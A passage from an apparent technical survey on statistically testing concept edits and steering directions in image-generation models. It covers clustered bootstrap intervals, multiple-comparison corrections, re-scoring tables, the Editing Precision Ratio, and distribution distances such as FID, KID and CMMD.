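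The simplest direct method is to average the before-and-after differences within each prompt, then treat the 50 averages as the data. Their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{50}$ is the standard error of the change. McNemar's test in its usual form needs independent pairs, but pairs from the same prompt are usually correlated, so running it on all 1,000 pairs would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

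The bootstrap can also produce a 95% interval for almost any statistic. The tester draws 50 prompts at random from the original 50, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each time a prompt is drawn, all of its seeds and both pictures of every pair are included. The tester recalculates the statistic, repeats the draw several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For prevalence after edit B, this gives roughly 8% to 30%.

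Resampling single pictures instead would again make the result look more precise than it is. The *evalci* library resamples whole clusters because treating repeated samples of one question as independent understates the error. The bootstrap also needs a fair number of prompts. If a test has only five and the edit works on all of them, every resample gives a perfect score and the interval has zero width.

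### What to report besides the average

A histogram of per-prompt success rates would clearly separate A from B. Real differences between prompts can be nearly as large. In Orgad and colleagues' work on professions, women appeared in 76% of the pictures for "A painting of a designer" and 16% of those for "a designer laughing". With 24 pictures per prompt, this 60-point gap is about five standard errors.

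The tester should rerun the worst prompts on new seeds, then list them separately with their pictures. In edit A, all 50 prompts are equally likely to show the concept, yet there is a 59% chance that at least one will show it in 8 or more of its 20 pictures. That prompt would appear to fail at least 40% of the time, then drop back to about 18% on a second run. In edit B, the nine bad prompts would fail again every time.

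Several of the measures in I-CARE have this weakness. One takes the value for the worst-affected of the 99 concepts that an erasure should have spared. Each concept's value rests on four seeds, so the maximum partly reflects how noisy the values are.

A third useful figure is the share of prompts that meet a threshold, such as the concept still appearing in at least half the pictures. This share would be close to zero for edit A and 18% for edit B. The threshold should not be too close to the average. If it were "more than 20% of pictures", about 28% of the prompts in edit A would meet it by chance, although the true rate is 18% for all of them.

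### How published tests divide their pictures

TIMED, SEE and NetFive make very different choices. (NetFive is the set of 25 ImageNet categories in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*.) The last column applies the design effect, again with an illustrative $\rho$ of 0.3, to the pictures for one edit or one concept:

| Dataset | Prompts | Pictures per prompt | Total | Equivalent independent pictures |
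|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMED (positives for one edit) | 5 | 24 | 120 | 15 |
| SEE (one object) | 64 | 4 | 256 | 135 |
| NetFive (one concept) | 1 | 500 | 500 | 3 |

NetFive is designed to compare many concepts under one fixed description. It has the most pictures, and with 500 of them the margin of error on a detection rate for that description is at most 4.4 points. But it gives the least information about wordings in general, because an erasure could pass on all 500 pictures and fail on the first paraphrase, as AC did with birds.

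SEE comes out best, though 135 is probably too high because all 64 prompts for an object combine the same nine attribute words, making them more alike than 64 prompts from different users would be. SEE's matching seeds would allow a paired analysis, but the average accuracies that Saha and colleagues report don't show how many individual pictures changed in each direction. A small two-by-two table for each method would give these counts.

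TIMED tests each edit only lightly, but it has 104 edits, and its averages are meant to describe the editing method. For a claim about the method, the edits are the clusters, and 104 is a respectable number. Orgad and colleagues report a generality of 69.04% ± 2.15, where 2.15 is the standard deviation across seeds rather than across edits. It measures how much the average changes when the same prompts are run with new seeds, and it could be small even if a new set of edits gave a quite different result.

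### When the test finds no failures

If a tester draws 300 independent samples for an erased concept and the concept never appears, the true failure rate could still be around 1%. At a failure rate of $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{300}$, which stays above 5% for every $p$ up to about 1%. In general, if $n$ independent samples contain no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 samples with no failures, and lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

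Clustering weakens this result more than any other factor. If the 300 pictures came from 15 prompts with 20 seeds each, and failures depended entirely on the prompt, the tester would have only 15 independent observations without a failure, and up to 18% of prompts might still fail. Scorer errors also matter. A scorer that detects only 60% of failures raises the 1% limit to about 1.7%.

A random sample can set an upper limit on how often rare failures occur, but it is a poor way to find examples of them. For that, it is better to search where failures are likely, using paraphrases and sub-types. Failures found this way, like those from attack prompts, belong in a separate count.

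### Many comparisons, and choices made too late

If an edit is tested on 20 neighbouring concepts and none of them has changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each concept is tested at the 0.25% level. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the concepts it flags. It probably suits a first screen better, since the tester can rerun the flagged concepts on new seeds.

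In I-CARE, Benitez Pereira and colleagues ranked attributes, such as a person's occupation or fame, by how often they were significantly related to the damage. Each attribute had 49 measures and three erasure methods, or 147 combinations. An attribute with no relationship to the damage would still produce about seven significant results at the 5% level, and more if the analyst chose whichever of the two available tests gave the more significant result. Many of the measures also use the same pictures, so false positives would tend to occur together. A small lead in the ranking is therefore weak evidence that one attribute is more closely related to the damage than another.

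Benitez Pereira and colleagues also found that erasing a concept sometimes seemed to improve similar ones. For 2.7% of the erased concepts, the change in CLIP score had a significant positive correlation with at least one of four measures of similarity. If there were no relationship, a single measure would give a significant positive result 2.5% of the time at the usual significance level, and four independent measures almost 10% of the time. So 2.7% is about what chance would produce, or less. A few cases may still be real, because similar concepts usually get worse, which makes chance positive correlations rarer. The researchers accept that the cases could be statistical anomalies.

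Corrections like Bonferroni's only cover the comparisons that the tester counts. Somebody who tries several detector thresholds, drops a few awkward prompts and keeps adding seeds until the result looks good has made many more comparisons than the one they report. The tester can avoid this by choosing the prompts, seeds, scorer, thresholds, main measure and the size of change that would count as damage before generating any pictures with the edited model. Anything the tester notices later can go in the report as a lead to check on new prompts.

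Choosing settings for the edit also involves comparisons. Orgad and colleagues compared 32 versions of TIME on their eight validation entries and kept the one with the best harmonic mean of generality and specificity. It scored 66.6, while the best version without the extra wordings of the prompt scored 66.3, a gap far too small to be meaningful on eight edits. The top-scoring version in such a search tends to be partly lucky, so its validation score is likely to be too high. Here, the same version scored 68.7 on the 104 test entries, which gives no sign that the validation score was inflated, though the filtering of the test entries may have made them easier.

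## How is an edit along a concept direction tested?

An edit along a concept direction has an adjustable strength, so testing it means testing a family of edits, one for each strength. The image may not change at low strength and may become badly distorted at high strength. The direction also comes from a limited set of examples, and it may represent something other than the intended concept.

### Finding a direction and using it

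Write $h$ for the activations at one point in the network and $w$ for the direction, a vector of length 1 in the same space. To add the concept, the edit replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha w$, where $\alpha$ is the strength. To remove it, the edit replaces $h$ with

$$h - (w \cdot h)\,w ,$$

which deletes the part of $h$ that lies along $w$ and leaves the rest alone.

Researchers usually find $w$ by comparing the activations that produce pictures with the concept and pictures without it. They can fit a linear classifier, choosing $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive when the concept is present and negative when it isn't. Or they can take the difference between the two groups' average activations, $\mu_1 - \mu_0$, and rescale it to length 1.

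The two methods can give quite different directions. If the activations in both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best linear classifier points along $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$. This gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot within each group, much as $C^{-1}$ does in the GAN weight edits. Neither method can separate the concept from whatever accompanies it in the examples. If most of the smiling faces are women, $w$ will point partly towards women.

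The removal formula also relies on assumptions. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is the smallest change that prevents every linear classifier from detecting the concept, provided that $w$ is the difference of means and the activations have zero mean, equal variances and no correlations. Real activations don't meet these conditions. Suppose $w \cdot h$ averages 2 in pictures without the concept and 5 in pictures with it. Removal sets it to 0 in every picture, a value that may be unusual in either group. LEACE, an earlier formula that *MidSteer* builds on, corrects for this. If only the zero-mean condition failed, LEACE would set $w \cdot h$ to its overall average. But even a perfect result guarantees only that no linear classifier can detect the concept at that layer, and the later layers, which are not linear, may still produce it in the picture.

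A tester therefore can't check the edit by applying the classifier to the edited activations. Because $w$ has length 1,

$$w \cdot (h + \alpha w) = w \cdot h + \alpha ,$$

so every sample's score rises by exactly $\alpha$, even if $w$ is a random vector and the pictures look the same as before. The test has to score the pictures.

### Scoring again after the shift

Two GAN projects from 2019 and 2020 did this with a re-scoring test. Shen, Gu and colleagues built InterFaceGAN for faces, and Yang, Shen and Zhou built HiGAN for scenes. In both, the researchers generated pictures from random latent codes, scored them with trained attribute classifiers, and fitted a linear boundary between the codes of high-scoring and low-scoring pictures. To test a direction, they shifted other codes along it, generated the pictures again and scored them again. For direction $w_i$ and attribute $j$, the average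 change over $N$ latent codes $z_n$ is

$$\Delta_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[f_j\big(G(z_n + \alpha w_i)\big) - f_j\big(G(z_n)\big)\Big],$$

where $f_j$ is the scorer for attribute $j$. HiGAN's version counts a fall in the score as zero. It can therefore give a positive result for a direction that only adds noise.

Repeating the test for every direction and attribute gives a table like this one, with invented numbers:

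| Direction | Change in smiling | Change in age | Change in glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | +0.45 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Age | −0.05 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| Glasses | −0.01 | +0.12 | +0.50 |

The diagonal shows how well each direction changes its own attribute, and the other cells show side effects. Here, making people older also gives many of them glasses, perhaps because older people wore glasses more often in the training photographs. Adding glasses has a weaker effect on age, and part of that effect may be a scorer error, since a classifier that uses glasses as a sign of age will score people as older when only the glasses have changed.

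InterFaceGAN reduces the side effect by subtracting the overlap between the two directions. If $w_{\text{age}} \cdot w_{\text{glasses}} = 0.4$, then $w_{\text{age}} - 0.4\,w_{\text{glasses}}$ is at right angles to the glasses direction. The tester then has to fill in the age row again, because the generator isn't linear, so the side effect on glasses may shrink without disappearing.

Even a correct direction can have a limited effect on the picture. *On the "Steerability" of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Jahanian, Chai and Isola, 2019) tested directions for properties such as zoom, position and colour, and found that how far a picture could be shifted depended on how much the training photographs of its class varied in that property. If almost all the fire engines in the training photographs are red, the model may never produce a blue one, however large $\alpha$ is. Averaging results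 over all classes would mix these failures with ones that a better direction could fix.

### What the average change can hide

Suppose the mean score for smiling rises by 0.30 across 1,000 samples. Every score may have risen by 0.30, or 375 scores may have risen by 0.80 while the other 625 stayed the same. If every score started at 0.10 and a picture counts as smiling above 0.50, prevalence stays at zero in the first case and reaches 37.5% in the second.

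Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, show a similar contrast by editing the sex of the people Stable Diffusion draws. When they replaced the part of the prompt "a portrait of a mathematician" that represents sex with the corresponding part of "person", the model drew both men and women instead of almost only men. When they used the midpoint between "a male nurse" and "a female nurse", it drew androgynous figures. On a scale from 0 for male to 1 for female, both sets of pictures could average about 0.5.

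A histogram of the changes in individual samples separates these cases. If it has two peaks, the tester should look at what the unaffected samples have in common. They might be profile views, children, or faces that already smile.

### Directions in a diffusion model

In a diffusion model, each layer produces new activations at every denoising step, with a separate vector for each region of the image. A direction that works in the early steps, when the layout is forming, may have a different effect later, when the model is filling in detail.

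Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, compute a separate direction for every cross-attention layer and every denoising step. In a model with 16 such layers and 50 steps, this makes 800 vectors. They run the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "A picture of a man" with and without "baroque style". They average each layer's outputs over all the patches and then over the prompts, and take the difference. When the model draws a new picture, they apply the vector to each patch separately:

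$$h \;\to\; h - \beta\,\max(w \cdot h,\, 0)\,w .$$

The maximum, called clipping, leaves a patch unchanged if it points away from the concept. The edit uses $\beta = 2$, which reverses the component along $w$, whereas plain removal would set it to zero. In the paper's example, $w \cdot h$ for Snoopy was high on the patches that became Snoopy and low everywhere in pictures of Pikachu and a dog. This suggests that the direction is specific to Snoopy, but the example covers only one layer at one step. The averaging could also work poorly when the concept fills little of the frame in the example pictures, because most of the patches then show background. A test should include small and off-centre instances as well as portraits.

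Concept Algebra recomputes its directions while the picture is forming. At each step, Wang and colleagues run the network on prompts such as "a man" and "a woman" and treat the difference between the two noise predictions as the direction for sex. (A concept with more values, such as style, needs several prompts and gives a subspace.) With $P$ as the projection onto that direction or subspace, the edited prediction is

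$$\epsilon_{\text{edit}} = (I - P)\,\epsilon_{\text{original}} + P\,\epsilon_{\text{new}} .$$

This removes the old value of the concept and adds the new prompt's value in its place.

*FreeSliders* (Ezra, Zisling and colleagues, 2025) also uses noise predictions, but simply adds a multiple of the difference between the predictions for two opposite prompts, such as "brand new" and "wrecked" for a car's condition. It leaves the early steps unedited so that the main content forms first.

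In *CASL*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of the denoising network. The autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses these activations through a much larger set of units, few of which are active at once. They then fit a linear map from those units to changes in the activations, and use the unit with the largest weights to steer one attribute.

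MidSteer applies a matrix to the cross-attention outputs to replace one concept with another. It estimates the matrix from 1,000 samples for the concepts and 50,000 for the general spread of the activations.

The main image tests differ a great deal in size:

| Method | What the researchers measured | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Algebra | Human rankings of style and content | 49 combinations, 10 raters |
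| CASteer | Nudity detections | 4,703 prompts |
| CASteer | CLIP scores for Snoopy and five other concepts | 800 pictures per concept |
| FreeSliders | Range, smoothness and preservation | 10 concepts, 100 sliders each, 7 strengths |
| CASL | Change in the target compared with other attributes | 32 photographs per attribute |
| MidSteer | CLIP scores for the old, new and four unrelated concepts | 800 pictures per concept |

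The 800 pictures for CASteer and MidSteer come from 80 prompt templates with 10 seeds each. This covers seeds reasonably well, but the templates may be more alike than real users' prompts. The CASL test starts from real photographs, so it doesn't sample the model's own output distribution, and an edit could behave differently on pictures the model generates from scratch.

### Held-out samples and random directions

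A direction can separate a small set of examples almost perfectly and still be meaningless. Suppose 100 vectors of 512 random numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, are split at random into two groups of 50. The squared distance between the group averages is about $512 \times 2/50 = 20.5$, so the averages lie about 4.5 apart. Along the line between them, each group has a standard deviation of only about 1, so a boundary halfway between the averages would put about 99% of the 100 vectors on the correct side. But the groups differ only by chance, so the same boundary would do no better than a coin toss on new vectors.

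Held-out seeds and prompts therefore matter as much here as for weight edits, and ideally some of the prompts should come from a different source. Gaintseva and colleagues did this for nudity by building the CASteer vectors from 210 pairs of their own prompts and testing them on the published I2P collection. The same problem can occur in language models, where a forum author later noted that a direction worked much less well on altered data.

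A direction that classifies new samples well may still be poor for steering. In CASL, the single best unit for smiling distinguished smiling faces from others 67.1% of the time, while the best 16 units together did so 99.3% of the time. Yet He and colleagues found that steering with more units made the edit less precise. The additional units presumably respond to things that accompany a smile, which helps a classifier but makes the edit change those things too.

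Random directions are a useful control. In 512 dimensions, a random vector of length 1 typically has a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{512} \approx 0.04$ with $w$, so shifting along it should barely affect the concept. If random shifts of the same size raise the smiling score nearly as much as $w$ does, the scorer is probably reacting to general damage to the image. Random shifts also show how many of the side effects on other attributes come from disturbing the network at all.

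Random vectors may be too weak a control, because changes along directions in which the network's activations never vary can have little effect on its output. A fairer control is to shuffle the labels, recompute the difference of means and rescale it to the same length as $w$. With 19 shuffled directions, the probability that $w$ changes the target the most by chance is 1 in 20.

### Results by subgroup

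On the I2P prompts, the CASteer nudity vector reduced the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected from 646 to 7 with clipping and to 12 without it. To reduce inappropriate content more generally, Gaintseva and colleagues averaged the vectors for seven categories into one. This vector lowered the share of pictures that detectors flagged from 48.9% to 25.6%, slightly better than Receler's 27.0%.

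The categories behind that average look quite different:

| Category | Unedited | CASteer | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 44.2% | 29.0% | 28.6% |
| Harassment | 37.5% | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| Violence | 46.3% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| Self-harm | 47.9% | 26.2% | 24.8% |
| Sexual | 60.2% | 20.7% | 29.4% |
| Shocking | 59.5% | 34.0% | 34.8% |
| Illegal activity | 40.0% | 17.6% | 21.3% |

CASteer removed about two thirds of the sexual pictures but only about a third of those showing hate or harassment. Receler did better in four of the seven categories, including harassment, but CASteer leads overall, mainly because of its large advantage on sexual content.

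Theory can sometimes predict which subgroups an edit will fail on. Concept Algebra assumes that the features the model draws for one concept don't depend on the value of another. Sex and species break this assumption, because male deer usually have antlers and men don't. Wang and colleagues tested this combination, and the method failed as they expected. A tester can look for similar cases in advance by asking whether the concept looks the same in every subgroup. For example, "old" probably looks different in a person, a car and a tree.

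#### Pictures that already have the new concept

Edits that replace one concept with another need a subgroup that is easy to forget. Gaintseva and colleagues tried to turn horses into motorcycles in Stable Diffusion XL, and also tested prompts that asked for a motorcycle in the first place. These are the average CLIP scores:

| Method | Horse prompts: horse | Horse prompts: motorcycle | Motorcycle prompts: horse | Motorcycle prompts: motorcycle |
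|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 71.0 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 70.7 |
| Plain steering | 52.1 | 69.5 | 68.3 | 52.9 |
| LEACE-Switch | 51.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 | 53.3 |
| MidSteer | 51.2 | 68.7 | 51.9 | 70.7 |

A score of about 50 here means the object is absent, since the unedited model's motorcycle pictures score about that for "horse". All three methods look equally good on the horse prompts, but plain steering and LEACE-Switch also turned the motorcycles into horses.

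Plain steering uses $h - 2(w \cdot h)w$, which reverses the component along $w$, so it swaps horses and motorcycles if horses have a positive component and motorcycles a negative one. LEACE-Switch does the same after adjusting for the spread of the activations. MidSteer instead makes the edited activations vary with "horse" as the original ones varied with "motorcycle", and otherwise changes them as little as possible. The clipping in CASteer would probably also have protected the motorcycles, because it skips patches with a negative component. But clipping isn't a matrix multiplication, so it can't be built into the model's weights in the same way.

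The unrelated concepts showed much smaller differences. Plain steering reduced the score for cows from 72.7 to 70.9, and MidSteer to 72.2. Pigs, dogs and legislators hardly changed under any of the methods. If Gaintseva and colleagues had tested only horses and these four concepts, they would have missed the largest failure.

### The curve over strengths

Testing only one value of $\alpha$ can make a good direction look useless or a poor one look safe, so Ezra and colleagues plot the results over a range of strengths and measure three properties. In the formulas below, $x_\eta$ is the picture at strength $\eta$, and $a(x, c)$ is the CLIP similarity between picture $x$ and prompt $c$.

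Range is how far the concept moves between the ends of the scale. It averages the rise in similarity to the positive prompt $c_+$ and the fall in similarity to the negative prompt $c_-$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[a(x_{\max}, c_+) - a(x_{\min}, c_+) + a(x_{\min}, c_-) - a(x_{\max}, c_-)\Big].$$

Smoothness is the standard deviation of the changes in similarity from one slider strength to the next, so a slider that does nothing and then suddenly jumps scores badly. Preservation is the average perceptual distance from the unedited picture, measured with LPIPS, a network that compares pictures using features it has learned.

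They found that concepts saturate at different strengths. In their smiling example, the useful range extended to 8, while the standard test of an earlier method, Concept Sliders, stops at 3. Equal steps in strength also produced unequal changes in the picture, so they wrote a procedure that finds the saturation point and respaces the strengths to make the visible changes more even.

On images, respacing the strengths raised the overall score of Concept Sliders from 2.26 to 3.11 and that of FreeSliders from 3.04 to 3.56. The 0.85 gain for Concept Sliders is larger than the 0.45 gap that remains between the two methods. For every method, Ezra and colleagues report the better of the results with default and respaced strengths. This treats the methods equally, but choosing the strengths on separate samples would have avoided some upward bias.

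The overall score also depends almost entirely on range, so the separate values are more useful than the total. The score divides range by 1 plus the perceptual distance, then adds 1 minus the smoothness value. Prompt-to-Prompt, another method in the comparison, changed the pictures about seven times as much as FreeSliders (a perceptual distance of 0.125 against 0.018), but this lowers the first term by only about 10%. Smoothness varied too little between methods to make much difference.

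Strengths aren't comparable between methods either. In theory, a full switch happens at strength 2 for plain steering and at strength 1 for MidSteer. When Gaintseva and colleagues tried to replace violence with peace, they reported strengths of 3 and 5 for both:

| Method and strength | Violence | Peace | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.6 | 71.8 | 0.0 |
| Plain steering, 3 | 42.2 | 74.5 | 93.6 |
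| Plain steering, 5 | 20.8 | 96.5 | 122.2 |
| MidSteer, 3 | 12.5 | 90.5 | 101.5 |
| MidSteer, 5 | 6.0 | 94.0 | 134.6 |

FID is a distance between two sets of pictures, so a higher value here means a larger change from the unedited model. Plain steering at strength 5 had a higher peace score than MidSteer, although Gaintseva and colleagues describe MidSteer's score as the strongest. MidSteer also changed the pictures more than plain steering did at equal strength. However, MidSteer at strength 3 left less violence than plain steering at strength 5 and changed the pictures less overall, although its peace score was 6 points lower. Plotting violence against FID for all strengths would show whether this advantage holds across the whole range.

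### The Editing Precision Ratio

CASL comes with a measure that compresses a whole row of the re-scoring table into one number. The Editing Precision Ratio divides the average change in the target attribute by the average change in the others:

$$\text{EPR} = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n |f_{\text{target}}(x_n') - f_{\text{target}}(x_n)|}{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\frac{1}{N}\sum_n |f_j(x_n') - f_j(x_n)|},$$

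where $x_n$ and $x_n'$ are the original and edited pictures, and $L$ is the number of other attributes. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

Because the formula uses absolute values, an edit that makes half the people smile more and the other half smile less can get an excellent ratio. The ratio also counts a change in any other labelled attribute as a side effect. The labels for the face photographs include a slightly open mouth and high cheekbones, for example, and a convincing smile may well change both.

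To edit a photograph, one first has to recover the noise from which the model would draw it, and this reconstruction is imperfect. A sensible baseline is therefore a photograph that goes through the process with no edit. In the tests by He and colleagues, such photographs already had a ratio of 0.68 for smiling, compared with 4.47 after steering with CASL.

They also plot the ratio against strength. With one unit, the change in the target and the side effects on other attributes both grew, but the ratio stayed nearly constant. They take this as a sign that the unit represents a pure concept. The evidence is weak, because any direction would produce a constant ratio if all the scores rose in proportion to the strength. The comparison with several units is more informative, because the ratio fell as the strength increased.

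Which method came first depended on the scorer. He and colleagues trained four attribute classifiers on the same data and calculated the ratio with each. These are the results for smiling, with two of the competing methods:

| Classifier | No edit | Asyrp | SwiftEdit | CASL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.68 | 3.20 | 3.36 | 4.47 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.85 | 3.49 | 4.52 | 3.24 |
| VGG16 | 0.89 | 3.74 | 4.68 | 3.63 |
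| ViT-B/16 | 1.14 | 2.37 | 2.43 | 2.37 |

CASL ranks first for all five attributes under ResNet18, the classifier used in the paper's main comparison, but for only two under VGG16 and one under ViT-B/16. Greater accuracy on smiles doesn't explain the difference, since ResNet18 scored 93.4% and VGG16 scored 93.6%. Under VGG16, the unedited reconstructions had a ratio of 0.91 for big noses, higher than that of any edit. He and colleagues advise using the ratio only to compare methods under one fixed classifier, but the table suggests that even this ranking may change with the classifier.

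The small sample adds to the uncertainty. For big noses, ResNet18 gave CASL 1.06 and Concept Sliders 1.04. If the spread He and colleagues report is the standard deviation across the 32 photographs, each figure has a standard error of more than 0.1.

A test of a direction should therefore report the signed change in each attribute, as measured by at least two scorers that played no part in finding the direction or setting its strength. By that standard, CLIP is a weak check on CASL, which trains with a CLIP loss, and on FreeSliders, which uses CLIP to choose the strengths.

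Human raters can independently check an edit. Wang and colleagues asked ten people to judge pictures of unlikely combinations, such as a nuclear power plant in the style of a Baroque painting. The raters preferred Concept Algebra 47.6% of the time, compared with 16.2% for prompting alone and 16.4% for a method that adds the style without projecting. They judged all three bad 19.8% of the time. The reported standard error of 2.3 points treats all 490 judgements as independent, but they cover only 49 combinations, so it could be as high as 7 points. Even then, Concept Algebra's lead would be about three standard errors, so the preference is probably real for combinations of this kind.

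## Can one statistic compare the whole distribution before and after?

A scorer can only count concepts that someone has thought to look for. An alternative is to generate a large set of pictures with both the original and the edited model, and calculate a single number for how much the two sets differ. Nobody has to name a concept, so the number could reveal changes that nobody expected. However, each of the usual statistics is insensitive to some kinds of change, and all of them can miss damage that affects only a few prompts.

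These statistics all start by running the pictures through a trained network that turns each one into a vector of numbers, its features. They then compare the set of vectors from before the edit with the set from after it. If an edit changes something the features don't represent, no statistic built on them will detect the change.

### Fréchet Inception Distance

The most common of these statistics is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced to measure how closely a GAN's pictures resemble real photographs. It takes 2,048 features per picture from Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. For each set of pictures, the tester calculates the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features, then

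$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

With a single feature, FID reduces to $(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. FID therefore detects changes in the average features and in how they vary. Heusel and colleagues found that it rose steadily as they blurred pictures of faces, added noise, or replaced some of the pictures with unrelated photographs.

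The formula gives the true Fréchet distance only if the features are normally distributed. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) applied three normality tests to the Inception features of 30,000 MS-COCO photographs, and the features failed all of them. This matters because very different distributions can have the same mean and covariance. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) started from 512 images of random noise and adjusted them until their features had nearly the same mean and covariance as those of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for a fresh set of real photographs. An edit is unlikely to produce such images by accident, but a low FID doesn't guarantee similar pictures.

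Both sets were real photographs from the same source, so the score of 58.6 should have been zero. It is high because the samples are small. Even when two sets of $n$ pictures come from one distribution, their average features differ by chance, with an expected squared difference of $2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)/n$. Errors in the estimated covariances raise the score further. In another of Chen's comparisons, two sets of real photographs had an FID of 24.3 with 2,000 pictures in each and 1.99 with 25,000, so the bias fell roughly in proportion to $1/n$.

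Using equal numbers of pictures before and after doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) points out that the bias depends on the generator, which makes comparisons at a fixed sample size unreliable. Its remedy, FID∞, uses scores at several sample sizes to estimate the score for an infinitely large sample. Without such a correction, Jayasumana and colleagues needed more than 20,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion to get a reliable FID.

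### Maximum mean discrepancy, KID and CMMD

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares individual pictures rather than summaries of each set. It uses a kernel $k(x, y)$, a function that measures how similar two feature vectors are. If both sets come from the same distribution, pictures are on average as similar to those in the other set as to those in their own. With $x$ and $x'$ drawn from one distribution and $y$ and $y'$ from the other,

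$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x, x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y, y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x, y).$$

Averaging over all pairs of different pictures gives an unbiased estimate. Its expected value is zero when the distributions match, whatever the sample size, though small samples make it noisy. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) shows that FID has no unbiased estimator.

That paper also introduced the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which applies MMD to Inception features with the kernel $(x^\top y/d + 1)^3$, where $d$ is the number of features. KID doesn't assume the features are normally distributed, but because the kernel is cubic, it can't distinguish distributions whose moments match up to the third order. Jayasumana and colleagues proposed CMMD, which uses CLIP features and the kernel $\exp(-\lVert x-y \rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$ with $\sigma = 10$, and multiplies the result by 1,000. With this kernel, the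 true MMD is zero only if the two feature distributions are identical.

Jayasumana and colleagues compared the statistics with human judgement by having raters choose between pictures from Muse, a text-to-image model, and from a version of Muse that they had stopped early to make its pictures worse. Raters preferred the full model on 92.5% of 1,633 prompts. CMMD also ranked the full model higher, with a distance from real photographs of 0.721, against 0.951 for the worse model. FID (21.40 for the full model, 18.42 for the worse one) and KID (0.0105 and 0.0080) both ranked the worse model higher. KID doesn't share FID's bias or its assumption of normality, so the Inception features are the likelier cause of the error. The human evaluation covers only two versions of one model, though. CLIP features have limits too, and *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on generated medical scans, notes that CLIP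 was trained on natural images.

Paired samples need a small correction to the MMD estimate. The last term compares every "before" picture with every "after" picture, including the $n$ pairs that share a prompt and seed and so are unusually alike. With the CMMD kernel, the estimate before scaling would be $-2(1-\bar{k})/n$ instead of 0 for an edit that changed nothing, where $\bar{k}$ is the average similarity between different pictures. Leaving the matched pairs out of the last term removes this error.

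### Classifiers, precision and recall

A tester can also train a classifier to tell the two sets apart and check its accuracy on pictures it hasn't seen. If the distributions are the same, the accuracy should be close to 50%. With 1,000 held-out pictures, an accuracy above about 53% would be hard to attribute to chance. Given enough training pictures, this test can detect any difference the classifier can learn. Both pictures in a pair should go into the same half of the data, because otherwise the classifier may recognise a scene it saw in training and give the wrong answer. The pictures it classifies most confidently can show what the difference is.

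Precision and recall replace the single distance with two numbers. The usual version draws a sphere around each picture's features, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the same set. When the original model's pictures are the reference, precision is the share of the edited model's pictures that fall inside at least one of the original model's spheres. Recall is the share of the original model's pictures that fall inside at least one of the edited model's spheres. Precision falls if the edited model draws things the original never drew, and recall falls if it stops drawing things the original did. A clean erasure should lower recall and leave precision high. With small samples the spheres are large, and those around a few unusual pictures can cover far too much of the feature space. Density and coverage reduce this problem. Density counts how many of the original model's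 spheres each of the edited model's pictures falls into, and coverage is the share of the original model's spheres that contain at least one of the edited model's pictures.

Chen measured how often each statistic detected a known change to the features of real photographs, using only 200 pictures per set and a 5% significance level. A statistic insensitive to the change would still give a significant result about 5% of the time.

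| Change | FID | KID | Classifier | Recall | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features 5% closer to their average | 8% | 6% | 3% | 68% | 96% | 18% |
| Random noise added to the features | 7% | 7% | 5% | 26% | 86% | 39% |
| All features shifted in one direction | 67% | 97% | 11% | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Two of ten classes missing | 93% | 88% | 15% | 10% | 6% | 86% |

None of these six statistics detected all four changes well. FID and KID detected missing classes well but almost never detected a small loss of variety, while density did the opposite. The classifier did badly on all four, probably because 200 pictures per set is too few to train it. Chen's own statistic, ZID, combines several comparisons and detected every change in the table at least 68% of the time. These are artificial changes to features, though, and an edited model may combine several of them.

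### Why TIME's FID and specificity disagree

Published tests of edits often report FID as evidence that the edit did no general harm. Orgad and colleagues report that TIME lowered FID from 12.67 to 12.10, which makes the edited models look very slightly better, since lower is better. But specificity on the same edits fell from 90.13% to 68.34%.

Both results can be correct because the specificity prompts name close neighbours of the edited concept, while the FID prompts are 30,000 general captions from MS-COCO. Suppose 1% of the captions (300) mention a close neighbour. If specificity fell by the same 22 points on those captions, the edits would spoil about 65 of the 30,000 pictures. Each edited model also generated only a small part of the pictures, and the 104 edits change different things, so a few green foxes from one model and a few wooden plinths from another would not shift the average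 features in any consistent direction.

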